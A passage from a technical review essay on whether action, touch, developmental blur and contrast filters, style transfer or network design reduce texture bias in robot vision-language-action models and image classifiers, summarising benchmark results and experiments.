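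*Leap-VLA* (2026) challenges the argument from action more directly. The model completed 77.2% of tasks with a new camera position and 68.4% with a new starting pose, well above most of the models in the table. But it completed only 55.6% with new backgrounds and 53.5% with new lighting, 35 to 40 points behind the strongest earlier models. Its developers say its vision relies on geometry and motion but is too closely fitted to the colours and lighting of its training scenes. If they are right, a robot can learn much about geometry without learning to ignore surface appearance.

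### Changing the surface of the handled object

LIBERO-Plus changes the surroundings but not the surfaces of the objects. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) separately varies the texture of the handled object, the object that receives it, the table and the background. It also varies the colour of each one separately, which avoids confusing colour with texture. The benchmark has 28 simulated tasks for one or two robot arms, including stacking cubes, hammering a nail and pouring from a pot.

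They compared π0.5, a large VLA, with ACT, a much smaller model that had no earlier training. Both learned from 100 demonstrations per task, all with the usual surfaces, and then attempted each task 200 times under each change. Averaged over all the visual changes, ACT's success rate fell by about 29 percentage points on both the one-armed and the two-armed tasks, while π0.5's fell by 8 points on the one-armed tasks and 10 on the two-armed tasks.

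These averages also include changes in colour, lighting, camera position and the number of objects, so they don't measure the effect of texture alone. π0.5's success rate also had less room to fall. With nothing changed, it succeeded in 21.2% of attempts at the one-armed tasks and 12.6% at the two-armed ones, compared with 29.2% and 44.5% for ACT.

Morgan and colleagues suggest that π0.5 was steadier because of its vision encoder, a version of SigLIP with about 400 million parameters. SigLIP belongs to the family of caption-trained encoders that did well on the visual anagrams, and π0.5's version was trained further on images and text from the web. ACT's encoder has about 11 million parameters. If this explanation is right, the resistance to visual change comes largely from training on images and text rather than on action. The comparison can't establish this, because π0.5 had also trained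 on far more robot data.

The team repeated five of the tasks on a physical robot with ACT, changing colour, lighting, object size and the instruction, but not texture. The simulation's predictions of how much of its normal success the robot would keep after each change were off by about 12 points on average.

Giving the handled object a new texture comes closer to a cue-conflict image than anything in LIBERO-Plus, but it still doesn't require the robot to identify the object. If a single cube is within reach, the robot can lift it correctly without classifying it. To choose between a cat-shaped toy with elephant skin and an elephant-shaped toy with cat fur, it would have to rely on either shape or texture.

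### Patterned tablecloths on real robots

In *CLAP*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a two-armed robot put a doll in a box and close the lid, first on the usual table and then on a patterned tablecloth. They tested four models, including π0, π0.5 and their own. No model's success rate fell by more than 10 percentage points at either stage, and π0.5's did not fall at all. But each model had only ten attempts, so a 10-point drop means just one more failure, and the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

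CLAP is designed to separate movement from appearance. It first compresses recorded robot movements into a vocabulary of 256 codes. Another network receives two video frames and infers which codes would account for the change between them. Contrastive learning matches the inferred codes to the robot's actual movement, while a separate set of codes captures irrelevant changes, such as a shifting background. Without the contrastive step, average success on picking and flower-arranging tasks fell from 60.0% to 53.8%. The team didn't repeat this comparison with the tablecloth, so it is unclear whether the step protects against new patterns.

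Vo and colleagues, who ran 50 attempts per condition, found much larger effects. They fine-tuned four existing VLAs on 2,000 demonstrations in which a robot arm put one of eight grocery items into a bin. The items always stood alone on the same table. The researchers then covered the table with a different cloth, scattered coloured papers over it or replaced the backdrop behind it.

The new backdrop caused only a mild decline in three of the four models. Coloured papers typically reduced success by 10 to 15 points, and the tablecloth by a further 5 to 15. Adding the new backdrop to the tablecloth made no noticeable difference. Surfaces that touch the object therefore mattered more than distant ones, perhaps because the robot has to find the object's edges against them.

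π0.5 did worst in this experiment, falling almost to zero with the coloured papers, although it was unaffected by the tablecloth in the CLAP test. The two teams used different robots, tasks and demonstrations, and Vo and colleagues gave every model the same training settings, which may have suited π0.5 badly. Whatever the cause, a VLA's resistance to new surfaces doesn't seem to be a fixed property that it keeps through fine-tuning.

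Vo and colleagues' own system, OBEYED-VLA, still succeeded in at least 80% of attempts with every new background. It works by removing the background before the VLA receives the images:

1. A segmentation model outlines every object in the camera views.
2. A vision-language model picks out the objects that the instruction mentions.
3. The system blanks out everything else.
4. A depth model replaces the remaining pixels with estimates of distance, which removes colour and most texture.

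The researchers measured the contribution of each part in cluttered scenes with four distracting objects, but not with the new tablecloths. π0 alone succeeded in 5% of attempts with familiar objects and 11% with unfamiliar ones. Blanking out everything irrelevant raised these figures to 83% and 70%, and adding depth raised them further to 85% and 78%. Most of the benefit came from selecting the right objects, and depth helped mainly with unfamiliar ones.

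This is some of the clearest evidence that depth can help a robot when appearance is unreliable. But engineers removed the texture from the robot's input, using modules trained on pictures, so the robot did not learn to ignore texture by acting. The depth estimates also come from ordinary camera images, and models that estimate depth this way can mistake a painted surface for a solid object, as Nguyen and colleagues showed with street art.

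Changes to training have also reduced failures. *Training-Time Partial Visual Evidence in World-Action Models* (2026) describes a two-armed robot whose model was trained on partly corrupted camera views. Its success rate averaged 68.0% across four visual changes, compared with 15.3% after standard training. Some backgrounds remained difficult. With a brown one, the robot picked up a particular cube in only 9 of 30 attempts.

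Another approach is to preserve the vision encoder's pretrained features. *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025) reports that this made two VLAs much more reliable when the background was missing or the scene had a new appearance. Tsagkas and colleagues froze the vision models entirely. They also hid the detailed image features in half of the training examples, so the robot had to rely on the object's location and the name of the skill. Both methods are based on the idea that robot training may damage good visual features, which is close to the opposite of the original hypothesis.

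### Which vision encoders cope with new surfaces

If manipulation teaches useful visual features, encoders designed for it should cope better with new surfaces than encoders trained on ordinary photographs. *What Makes Pre-trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?* (Burns, Witzel and colleagues, 2023) tested this with fifteen encoders, all now old. Four were designed for robots and had learned mainly from videos of people handling objects. One of them, R3M, did worst in Parthasarathy and colleagues' comparison with human vision.

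The researchers froze each encoder and trained a small network on top of it to imitate demonstrations of ten simulated tasks, such as opening a microwave. They then changed the lighting, the textures or the number of objects. Before these changes, R3M and another robot encoder, VIP, did better than the standard encoders. After them, the best encoder designed for robots ranked seventh of the fifteen. The average success rate of one version of MVP, a third robot encoder, fell from 39.9% to 6.6%.

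Shape bias did not reliably predict which encoders would cope with visual changes. It correlated well with success among the ResNets but hardly at all among the vision transformers. Of two networks trained with DINO, the ResNet-50 had a strong shape bias and the transformer did not, yet the transformer coped much better with the changes. The analysis left out the robot encoders because no classifiers were available to turn their features into ImageNet labels.

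Among transformers, a better predictor was how well the encoder's attention picked out whole objects. Burns and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard index:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

where $A$ is the region the encoder attends to and $B$ is the region the object occupies. If each covers 60 patches of the image and they share 40, the union is 80 patches and the index is 0.5. Encoders with a high index lost less when the scene changed, even when the change was to add more objects. This fits with OBEYED-VLA, where separating the object from its surroundings did most of the work, and with the finding that masking the background raises networks' scores on cue-conflict images.

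They also compared two transformers on a real robot that had to pick up a screwdriver in a new position and under different lighting. The one with better object attention, trained on ordinary photographs, succeeded in four of ten attempts, while the one designed for robots never succeeded.

In *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance*, Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues (2026) tested nine encoders in three simulators to find a better predictor of a robot's success. They trained linear layers to read a full description of the scene from each encoder's output, including the position, orientation, size and material of each object, the lighting and the angles of the robot's joints. The accuracy of this description predicted success better than shape bias, ImageNet accuracy, depth estimation or segmentation, the labelling of image regions. No encoder was best in all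 three simulators, and segmentation was a good predictor only in RoboCasa, where the test scenes differ markedly from the training scenes.

Dong and colleagues measured overall success rather than success with new textures. Still, an encoder scores higher on their measure if it represents what an object is made of, so the best encoders for robots may not be those that discard surface information. A robot might grip glass and rubber differently, and visible texture helps to distinguish them. The robot needs information about the surface, but that information shouldn't determine what it identifies the object as or where it locates the handle.

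### Copying recordings and practising

OpenVLA and WorldVLA were both trained to produce actions, yet both succeeded less than half as often when walls and tables changed. This is evidence against the claim that training on recorded actions is enough to make a model ignore surfaces. We can learn little from these failures about richer interaction, because a robot that has worked at only one table has had no chance to learn that table patterns vary. A fixed tablecloth never produces the inconsistent errors that led people to change their cue weights in Cesanek and Domini's experiments.

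Copying also doesn't show a model the results of its own mistakes. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *RobustVLA* that one bad movement can put a robot in a situation that its recordings don't cover, where it is more likely to make another. In theory, the total error can then grow with the square of the task's length, so doubling the length can quadruple the error. For a model that practises and can partly correct itself, the error only doubles.

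Practice alone may not prevent texture reliance either. RIPT-VLA learned partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and training favours the actions that succeed. Its success rate with new textures was 90.4%, slightly below the 92.4% of OpenVLA-OFT, which learned by imitation. If RIPT-VLA practised in scenes with the usual walls and tables, relying on their patterns would rarely have caused a failure, so training would have done little to discourage it.

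A robot would therefore need to practise on many different surfaces, but then any improvement might come from the variety rather than from acting. An experiment modelled on Held and Hein's kittens could separate these two effects. One model would practise with objects and tables whose patterns kept changing, and another would train on recordings of that practice. If both then named cue-conflict images by shape equally often, the benefit would have come from the varied surfaces and not from control over the actions.

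## Reducing texture reliance without touch or movement

A ResNet-50 trained only on still photographs can name cue-conflict images by shape almost as often as people do. In one recent experiment, filtering the photographs raised the network's shape bias from 34% to 90%. If a touch-trained model only beat an ordinary ResNet-50 on shape bias, that would therefore be weak evidence for the value of touch, because a simple change to the photographs can also raise shape bias.

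Some researchers doubt that any change to the training data is enough to fix texture reliance. They blame the design of the networks or the way training adjusts them. If they are right, touch and movement may not help much either.

### Photographs filtered to match a child's sight

Newborns see a blurred, faint and almost colourless world, and parts of their sight take years to mature. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), Lu, Thorat and colleagues tested whether a network benefits from a similar start. They used published measurements of human sight from birth to age 25 to build three filters, which they call the developmental visual diet. During training, every photograph passed through the filters at a strength that depended on the network's current "age". The test images were always sharp.

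The first filter blurs the picture to imitate poor acuity. The amount of blur is

$$\sigma = \frac{4 \cdot (20/600) \cdot w}{100\,x}$$

where $w$ is the width of the picture in pixels and $x$ is the acuity. A person with 20/600 vision has to stand 20 feet from something that most adults can make out from 600, so $x$ is 1/30. In a picture 224 pixels wide, $\sigma$ is then about 9 pixels, enough to smear fur or wrinkles into a smooth surface. With 20/20 vision, it is only 0.3 pixels.

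The second filter imitates poor contrast sensitivity, the ability to see faint differences between light and dark. A computer can break any picture down into overlapping waves of light and dark, some broad and some fine. The filter deletes every wave whose power is below a threshold:

$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1 - C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)}$$

Here $P_{\max}$ is the power of the strongest wave, and $C_t$ is the contrast sensitivity at $t$ months of age, on a scale from 0 to 1. $\beta$ determines how high the filter's threshold is at birth, and $\lambda$ determines how quickly it falls afterwards. If $C_t$ is 0 and $\beta$ is 0.0001, the filter removes any wave with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest wave's power. When $C_t$ reaches 0.5, the threshold is half as high.

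Unlike blurring, which removes fine waves even if they are strong, the contrast filter removes weak waves, even broad ones. The filter removes the faint grain of a dark cat's fur but should keep the cat's outline against a pale wall.

The third filter mixes the colour picture with a grey copy:

$$I_t = (1 - S_t)\,I_{\text{grey}} + S_t\,I_{\text{colour}}$$

The colour sensitivity $S_t$ rises from 0 in a newborn to 1 in an adult.

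Lu and colleagues tried a range of settings on a small collection of photographs and picked three: one that favoured accuracy, one that favoured shape bias and one in between. They then trained ResNet-50s with these settings on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. Without the filters, the network had a shape bias of 34% and classified 63.0% of ordinary photographs correctly. The version that favoured accuracy had a shape bias of 70% and an accuracy of 65.0%. The balanced version reached a shape bias of 83%, but its accuracy fell to about 58.7%. The version that favoured shape reached 90%, but its accuracy fell further.

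The 70% accuracy is in some ways the most convincing of these results. Damage to a network can also raise its shape bias, as low numerical precision does, but it would not have made the network more accurate. The balanced version was also about twice as accurate as the ordinary network under heavy noise, blur or simulated bad weather.

Each pass through the photographs ages the network by four months in the version that favoured accuracy, two in the balanced version and one in the version that favoured shape. Training lasted 300 passes, so at four months per pass a network would reach the age of 25 after 75 passes. The version that favoured accuracy apparently spent most of its training on clear pictures and still kept a shape bias of 70%, which suggests that the early pictures had a lasting effect.

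These results call for some caution because the researchers chose the settings after seeing how they affected shape bias, which favours good scores on the same test. They also report the median across the sixteen classes instead of pooling all the answers, so their figures aren't exactly comparable with the 22% and 95.9% from 2018. But they applied the chosen settings without further tuning to ImageNet and to eight other network designs, including two vision transformers. The balanced diet raised shape bias every time, so a lucky choice of settings is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

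### Order, contrast and blur

Lu and colleagues tested whether the order of the filters matters or whether they simply work like any other augmentation. They trained networks on the balanced diet with the ages shuffled, so that a picture filtered to simulate a newborn's vision might follow one filtered to simulate an adult's. From the equivalent of about 20 months onwards, networks trained in the normal age order had a consistently higher shape bias. They also gave more shape answers and fewer texture answers. The order therefore seems to matter, although each version of the experiment had only three training runs.

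The researchers also trained networks with every combination of the three filters. Contrast alone produced a shape bias of 73%, compared with 85% for the full diet in this experiment. Acuity alone produced 41%, and acuity and colour together 44%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gap between contrast and acuity is large.

This was surprising because earlier work on infant vision and neural networks had focused on blur. Lu and colleagues suggest that not all broad detail helps with recognising shape. Blurring keeps both the strong broad waves, which mostly carry the overall structure of a scene, and the weak ones, which look like little more than an even texture. Contrast sensitivity also matures more slowly than acuity, so the contrast filter affects more of the training.

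Removing colour, including with an artificial retina, had made Pandey and colleagues' networks group objects by shape instead of colour. But on images that set shape against texture, adding the colour filter to the acuity filter raised shape bias by only three points.

Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, had already found that blur does little by itself. They trained AlexNets on about 40,000 photographs from the sixteen classes of the cue-conflict test. Some networks were trained only on sharp pictures, some only on blurred ones, and some on an even mixture throughout. A fourth group started with strongly blurred pictures, and the blur was reduced in steps until only sharp pictures were used for the last 20 of the 60 passes.

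Training on a mixture of blurred and sharp images made networks about as good as people at recognising blurred objects. Changing gradually from blurred to sharp images, which is closer to a child's experience, hardly helped. Even the mixture reduced texture bias only slightly. Yoshihara and colleagues also covered alternate squares of each picture in grey, which leaves the overall arrangement visible. People recognise objects well in such pictures, but the networks did not, and blur training made no difference.

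A network can learn to recognise objects in blurred images without learning to prefer shape in sharp ones. The poor result for gradual sharpening also shows that following the order in which children's vision develops isn't enough. Yoshihara and colleagues mention earlier research in which gradual sharpening helped networks recognise faces, but later studies did not find the same benefit for objects.

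### Shapes hidden in scenes

People can see a cat in a picture of a village when the roofs and streets form the cat's outline. IllusionBench has 6,874 pictures like this. Each hides one of sixteen shapes, such as a guitar or a teapot, in one of eleven kinds of scene, such as a forest or a market. Lu and colleagues recorded how often each model's answer matched the hidden shape and how often it matched the scene.

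| Model | Answers that matched the hidden shape, % |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary photographs | 8.7 |
| ResNet-50, restyled photographs | 14.3 |
| ResNet-50, diet favouring accuracy | 16.4 |
| ResNet-50, diet favouring shape | 36.2 |
| Large vision transformer (ViT-L) | 17.1 |
| CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder | 16.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o | 15.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.2 |

The diet that favoured shape raised ResNet-50's score about fourfold on a test quite unlike the conflict images. The same network named the scene in only 20.1% of pictures, compared with about 60% for most other models, but it also gave more unrelated answers, in roughly 44% of pictures. The diet that preserved accuracy did no better than CLIP on this test, even though its shape bias was 70%, so most of the improvement in finding hidden shapes came with worse ordinary recognition.

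The scores of the three vision-language models (VLMs) at the bottom of the table are hard to interpret. Lu and colleagues say these models were explicitly prompted to find the shape, but the instruction they print is to act as an ImageNet classifier and choose one of 1,000 labels, with no mention of a hidden shape. A model that labels a picture of a village as a village has followed that instruction reasonably well. All three models are also old, so the table doesn't show what current VLMs can do, especially when a user asks them to look for a shape.

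### Is an immature eye a kind of body?

A supporter of the embodied view could claim the visual diet as a success for that view, because its filters imitate the limits of a developing eye, and cameras don't go through that development.

But the diet uses photographs from existing collections and adds no signal from outside the image, so it involves neither embodied experience nor grounding. Pandey and colleagues similarly list embodied experience and a biologically plausible sensor as separate ingredients of shape perception. If anything the body does to incoming light counted as embodiment, engineers could give a model a body by editing its training photographs, and the claim that models need bodies would have little practical meaning.

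The diet is also a rival explanation of why people rely on shape. Lu and colleagues note that children born with cataracts can have lasting difficulties with recognition after surgery, and think this is probably because they missed part of the slow development of normal sight. If so, years of handling objects do not fully make up for what was missed. This evidence is indirect, because cataracts take away much more than a gradual improvement in contrast, and difficulty recognising things is different from relying on texture.

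The two explanations are compatible, since babies handle objects while their sight is still developing. Cai and Lin (2026), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, combine them by first training a network on video with infant-like colour and blur, then continuing with standard training that preserves the links between neighbouring frames. This method beat standard training without labels at recognising objects and perceiving depth in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* (2025) also reports that training on inputs that gradually improved led to more global, shape-based processing.

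Researchers could measure how much movement adds by training four networks of the same design on the same video. Two would learn from linked frames and two from single frames. One network in each pair would also receive the visual diet. If the single-frame network with the diet did as well on conflict images as the linked-frame network with the diet, movement would be unnecessary for reducing texture reliance. If linked frames helped only when combined with the diet, that would explain why video alone has produced mixed results.

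### Restyled photographs and image generators

The first successful remedy for texture reliance was more direct. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings. One elephant might have the brushwork of a seascape and another that of a portrait, so texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% after ordinary training.

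Style transfer had produced both the training images and the test images, so the score didn't show that the network recognised whole objects. The network could have learned to ignore the kind of pattern that style transfer adds. Later results support this explanation. Training on restyled images barely helps with visual anagrams, and the network trained this way identified only 14.3% of the shapes in IllusionBench.

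Hermann and colleagues found that colour distortion, noise and blur, which are less artificial than restyling, also substantially reduced texture bias. By combining them with less aggressive cropping, they trained networks that classified most ambiguous images by shape without any restyling. A test of the grounding hypothesis should therefore give the comparison model good augmentations as well as the same images. Otherwise, researchers might credit touch for a gain that adding noise to the images would have produced.

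Jaini, Clark and Geirhos took a different approach in *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023), which turned image generators into classifiers. Many such generators learn to remove noise from a picture with the help of a written description. To classify an image $x$, a program adds noise $\epsilon$ to it and has the generator estimate that noise once for each possible class $c$. It then chooses the class whose description gives the smallest average error:

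$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_c \; \mathbb{E}\left[\left\| \epsilon - \hat{\epsilon}(x + \epsilon,\, c) \right\|^2\right]$$

In simplified form, the method classifies an image as a cat if the description "a cat" leads to a better estimate than "an elephant". The real method also varies how much noise it adds.

The image generator Imagen had a shape bias of 99%, higher than people's 96% and higher than any version of the visual diet. Lu and colleagues' claim to the strongest reported reliance on shape therefore holds only if generators are excluded. Imagen had no body, but it had learned from a huge collection of captioned images.

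It isn't clear how much of this came from learning to generate pictures. Jaini and colleagues found that an ordinary ResNet-50 also became much more shape-biased when it was trained on photographs with similar noise. Noise hides the faint parts of a picture first, and the contrast filter deletes them, so the two methods may work for the same reason. Training with noise is also more practical than using a generator as a classifier, which is slow because the generator has to run repeatedly for every class.

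### Is the design of the network to blame?

Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that texture bias comes from the design of feed-forward convolutional networks, so more data or augmentation will not solve it. In these networks, information passes only from earlier layers to later ones. Their filters cover small areas, which favours local patterns. Pooling, which merges neighbouring values, helps a network recognise an object wherever it appears but discards the exact positions of its parts. Restyled photographs and similar remedies change the network's answers but not this mechanism, so Kayyam expects the bias to return when the images change.

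Kayyam supports the argument with a very small experiment. Each picture was 28 by 28 pixels and contained either a square filled with stripes or a circle filled with dots, so either shape or texture alone was enough to tell the two classes apart. The objects varied in size and position to prevent other shortcuts. Kayyam trained four kinds of network on 5,000 of these pictures, without augmentation, and repeated the training ten times. The networks were a CNN, a vision transformer, a multilayer perceptron (a simple network with no built-in notion of neighbouring pixels) and a "sparse" CNN that keeps only some of its units active.

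All four networks did almost perfectly when shape and texture agreed. When Kayyam swapped the textures, accuracy fell sharply because the predictions followed texture. The networks also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so suppressing one cue led to the same conclusion as putting the two in conflict. In the texture-only test, however, the pattern filled the whole picture, which may have made it easier to recognise than a single plain shape.

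The sparse CNN used shape more than the ordinary one, with no change in the data or the loss. Kayyam takes this as evidence that design matters, but the improvement disappeared on textured versions of two standard datasets of handwritten digits and clothes.

The experiment shows which cue these networks learn when both work equally well. It doesn't rule out that different data would change the preference, because Kayyam did not try any. Including a multilayer perceptron also complicates the argument, because if a network without convolution relies on texture too, convolution can't be the whole cause.

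Jarvers and Neumann (2024), in *Teaching deep networks to see shape*, used similar pictures to test whether networks are unable to learn shape or just learn something else first. In one set, horizontal rectangles were red or blue and vertical ones were green or magenta. ResNet-50, two transformers and another CNN all learned the colours and ignored the shapes. When the researchers swapped the colours, the networks got nearly every picture wrong. The same happened with striped rectangles, where stripe direction was the competing cue.

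Jarvers and Neumann then trained networks on plain grey shapes, so that shape was the only cue. Some designs could not learn the task, but the small CNNs learned it almost perfectly and still did well when the colours or stripes were restored. For these CNNs, at least, the design allowed shape recognition and something in the training discouraged it.

They trace this to gradient descent, which trains a network by adjusting it in small steps to reduce its error. An adjustment that improves the answer for one red rectangle also affects the answers for others. Red rectangles in the training pictures belong to the same class, so the adjustments add up and the network quickly learns the colour. The pictures that a shape-sensitive network groups together match the classes less well, so learning by shape is reinforced less. When they reduced the pull towards colour and texture, the networks learned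 to classify by shape.

Network design still had some influence. One small CNN made neighbouring locations compete for activity, which leaves fewer units active, as in Kayyam's sparse network. It classified 68.6% of the conflicting coloured rectangles by shape, but only 34.4% of the striped ones. A CNN with recurrent connections, which feed activity back into the network, did no better than the ordinary one. This result doesn't support Kayyam's recommendation of recurrent and feedback connections as one way forward, but the network was tiny and other forms of feedback might work better. Hermann and colleagues also found that networks designed to resemble the human visual system, and networks that replace convolution with attention, had about the same texture bias as ordinary CNNs.

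Kayyam also lists contour integration, the ability to join separate fragments into one outline, among the abilities today's models lack. *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration* describes networks without feedback that learned to detect contours much as people do. But they needed training on that specific kind of picture, and the study leaves open what would make the ability emerge from ordinary images.

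The visual diet is a more serious challenge because ResNet-50 is the kind of network Kayyam has in mind. When Lu and colleagues changed only the filters on its training photographs, its shape bias rose from 34% to 90%. This result makes it difficult to maintain the strong claim that data can't change what such a network relies on.

Network design may still limit how far better training can go, since even the best diet-trained network missed nearly two thirds of the shapes in IllusionBench. *Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, the formal abstract of Kayyam's paper, argues that apparent shape bias usually reflects local fragments of an outline rather than the arrangement of the whole object. More data and newer designs don't seem to have closed the gap with people either. In September 2026, researchers at New York University reported that modern image-recognition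 programs were still clearly worse than people at recognising shapes and silhouettes, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Studie* (2026). ntv's *KI scheitert oft an simplen Silhouetten* (2026) reports that they tested more than 200 models. As in the 2018 study, though, unfamiliarity could explain the difficulty with silhouettes.

Kayyam's prediction that texture bias will return is easy to test. Researchers could continue training a diet-trained ResNet-50 on ordinary sharp photographs with small random crops and track its shape bias. One version kept a shape bias of 70% after apparently spending most of its training on clear pictures, which suggests that the effect would last for some time. However, Lu and colleagues deliberately avoided very small crops, which are known to encourage texture reliance.

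If Kayyam is right about design, adding touch or movement to an ordinary CNN would only change the data again, and the texture bias would return in the same way. Experiments on grounding would then probably need networks of a different design to succeed. Jarvers and Neumann's explanation is more favourable to the hypothesis. A robot needs much the same grip for a striped mug and a dotted mug of the same shape, so learning to grasp them could make the network's adjustments for the two pictures reinforce each other. This would work only if the patterns varied independently of the grip. Labelled photographs of the same mugs might have the same effect.
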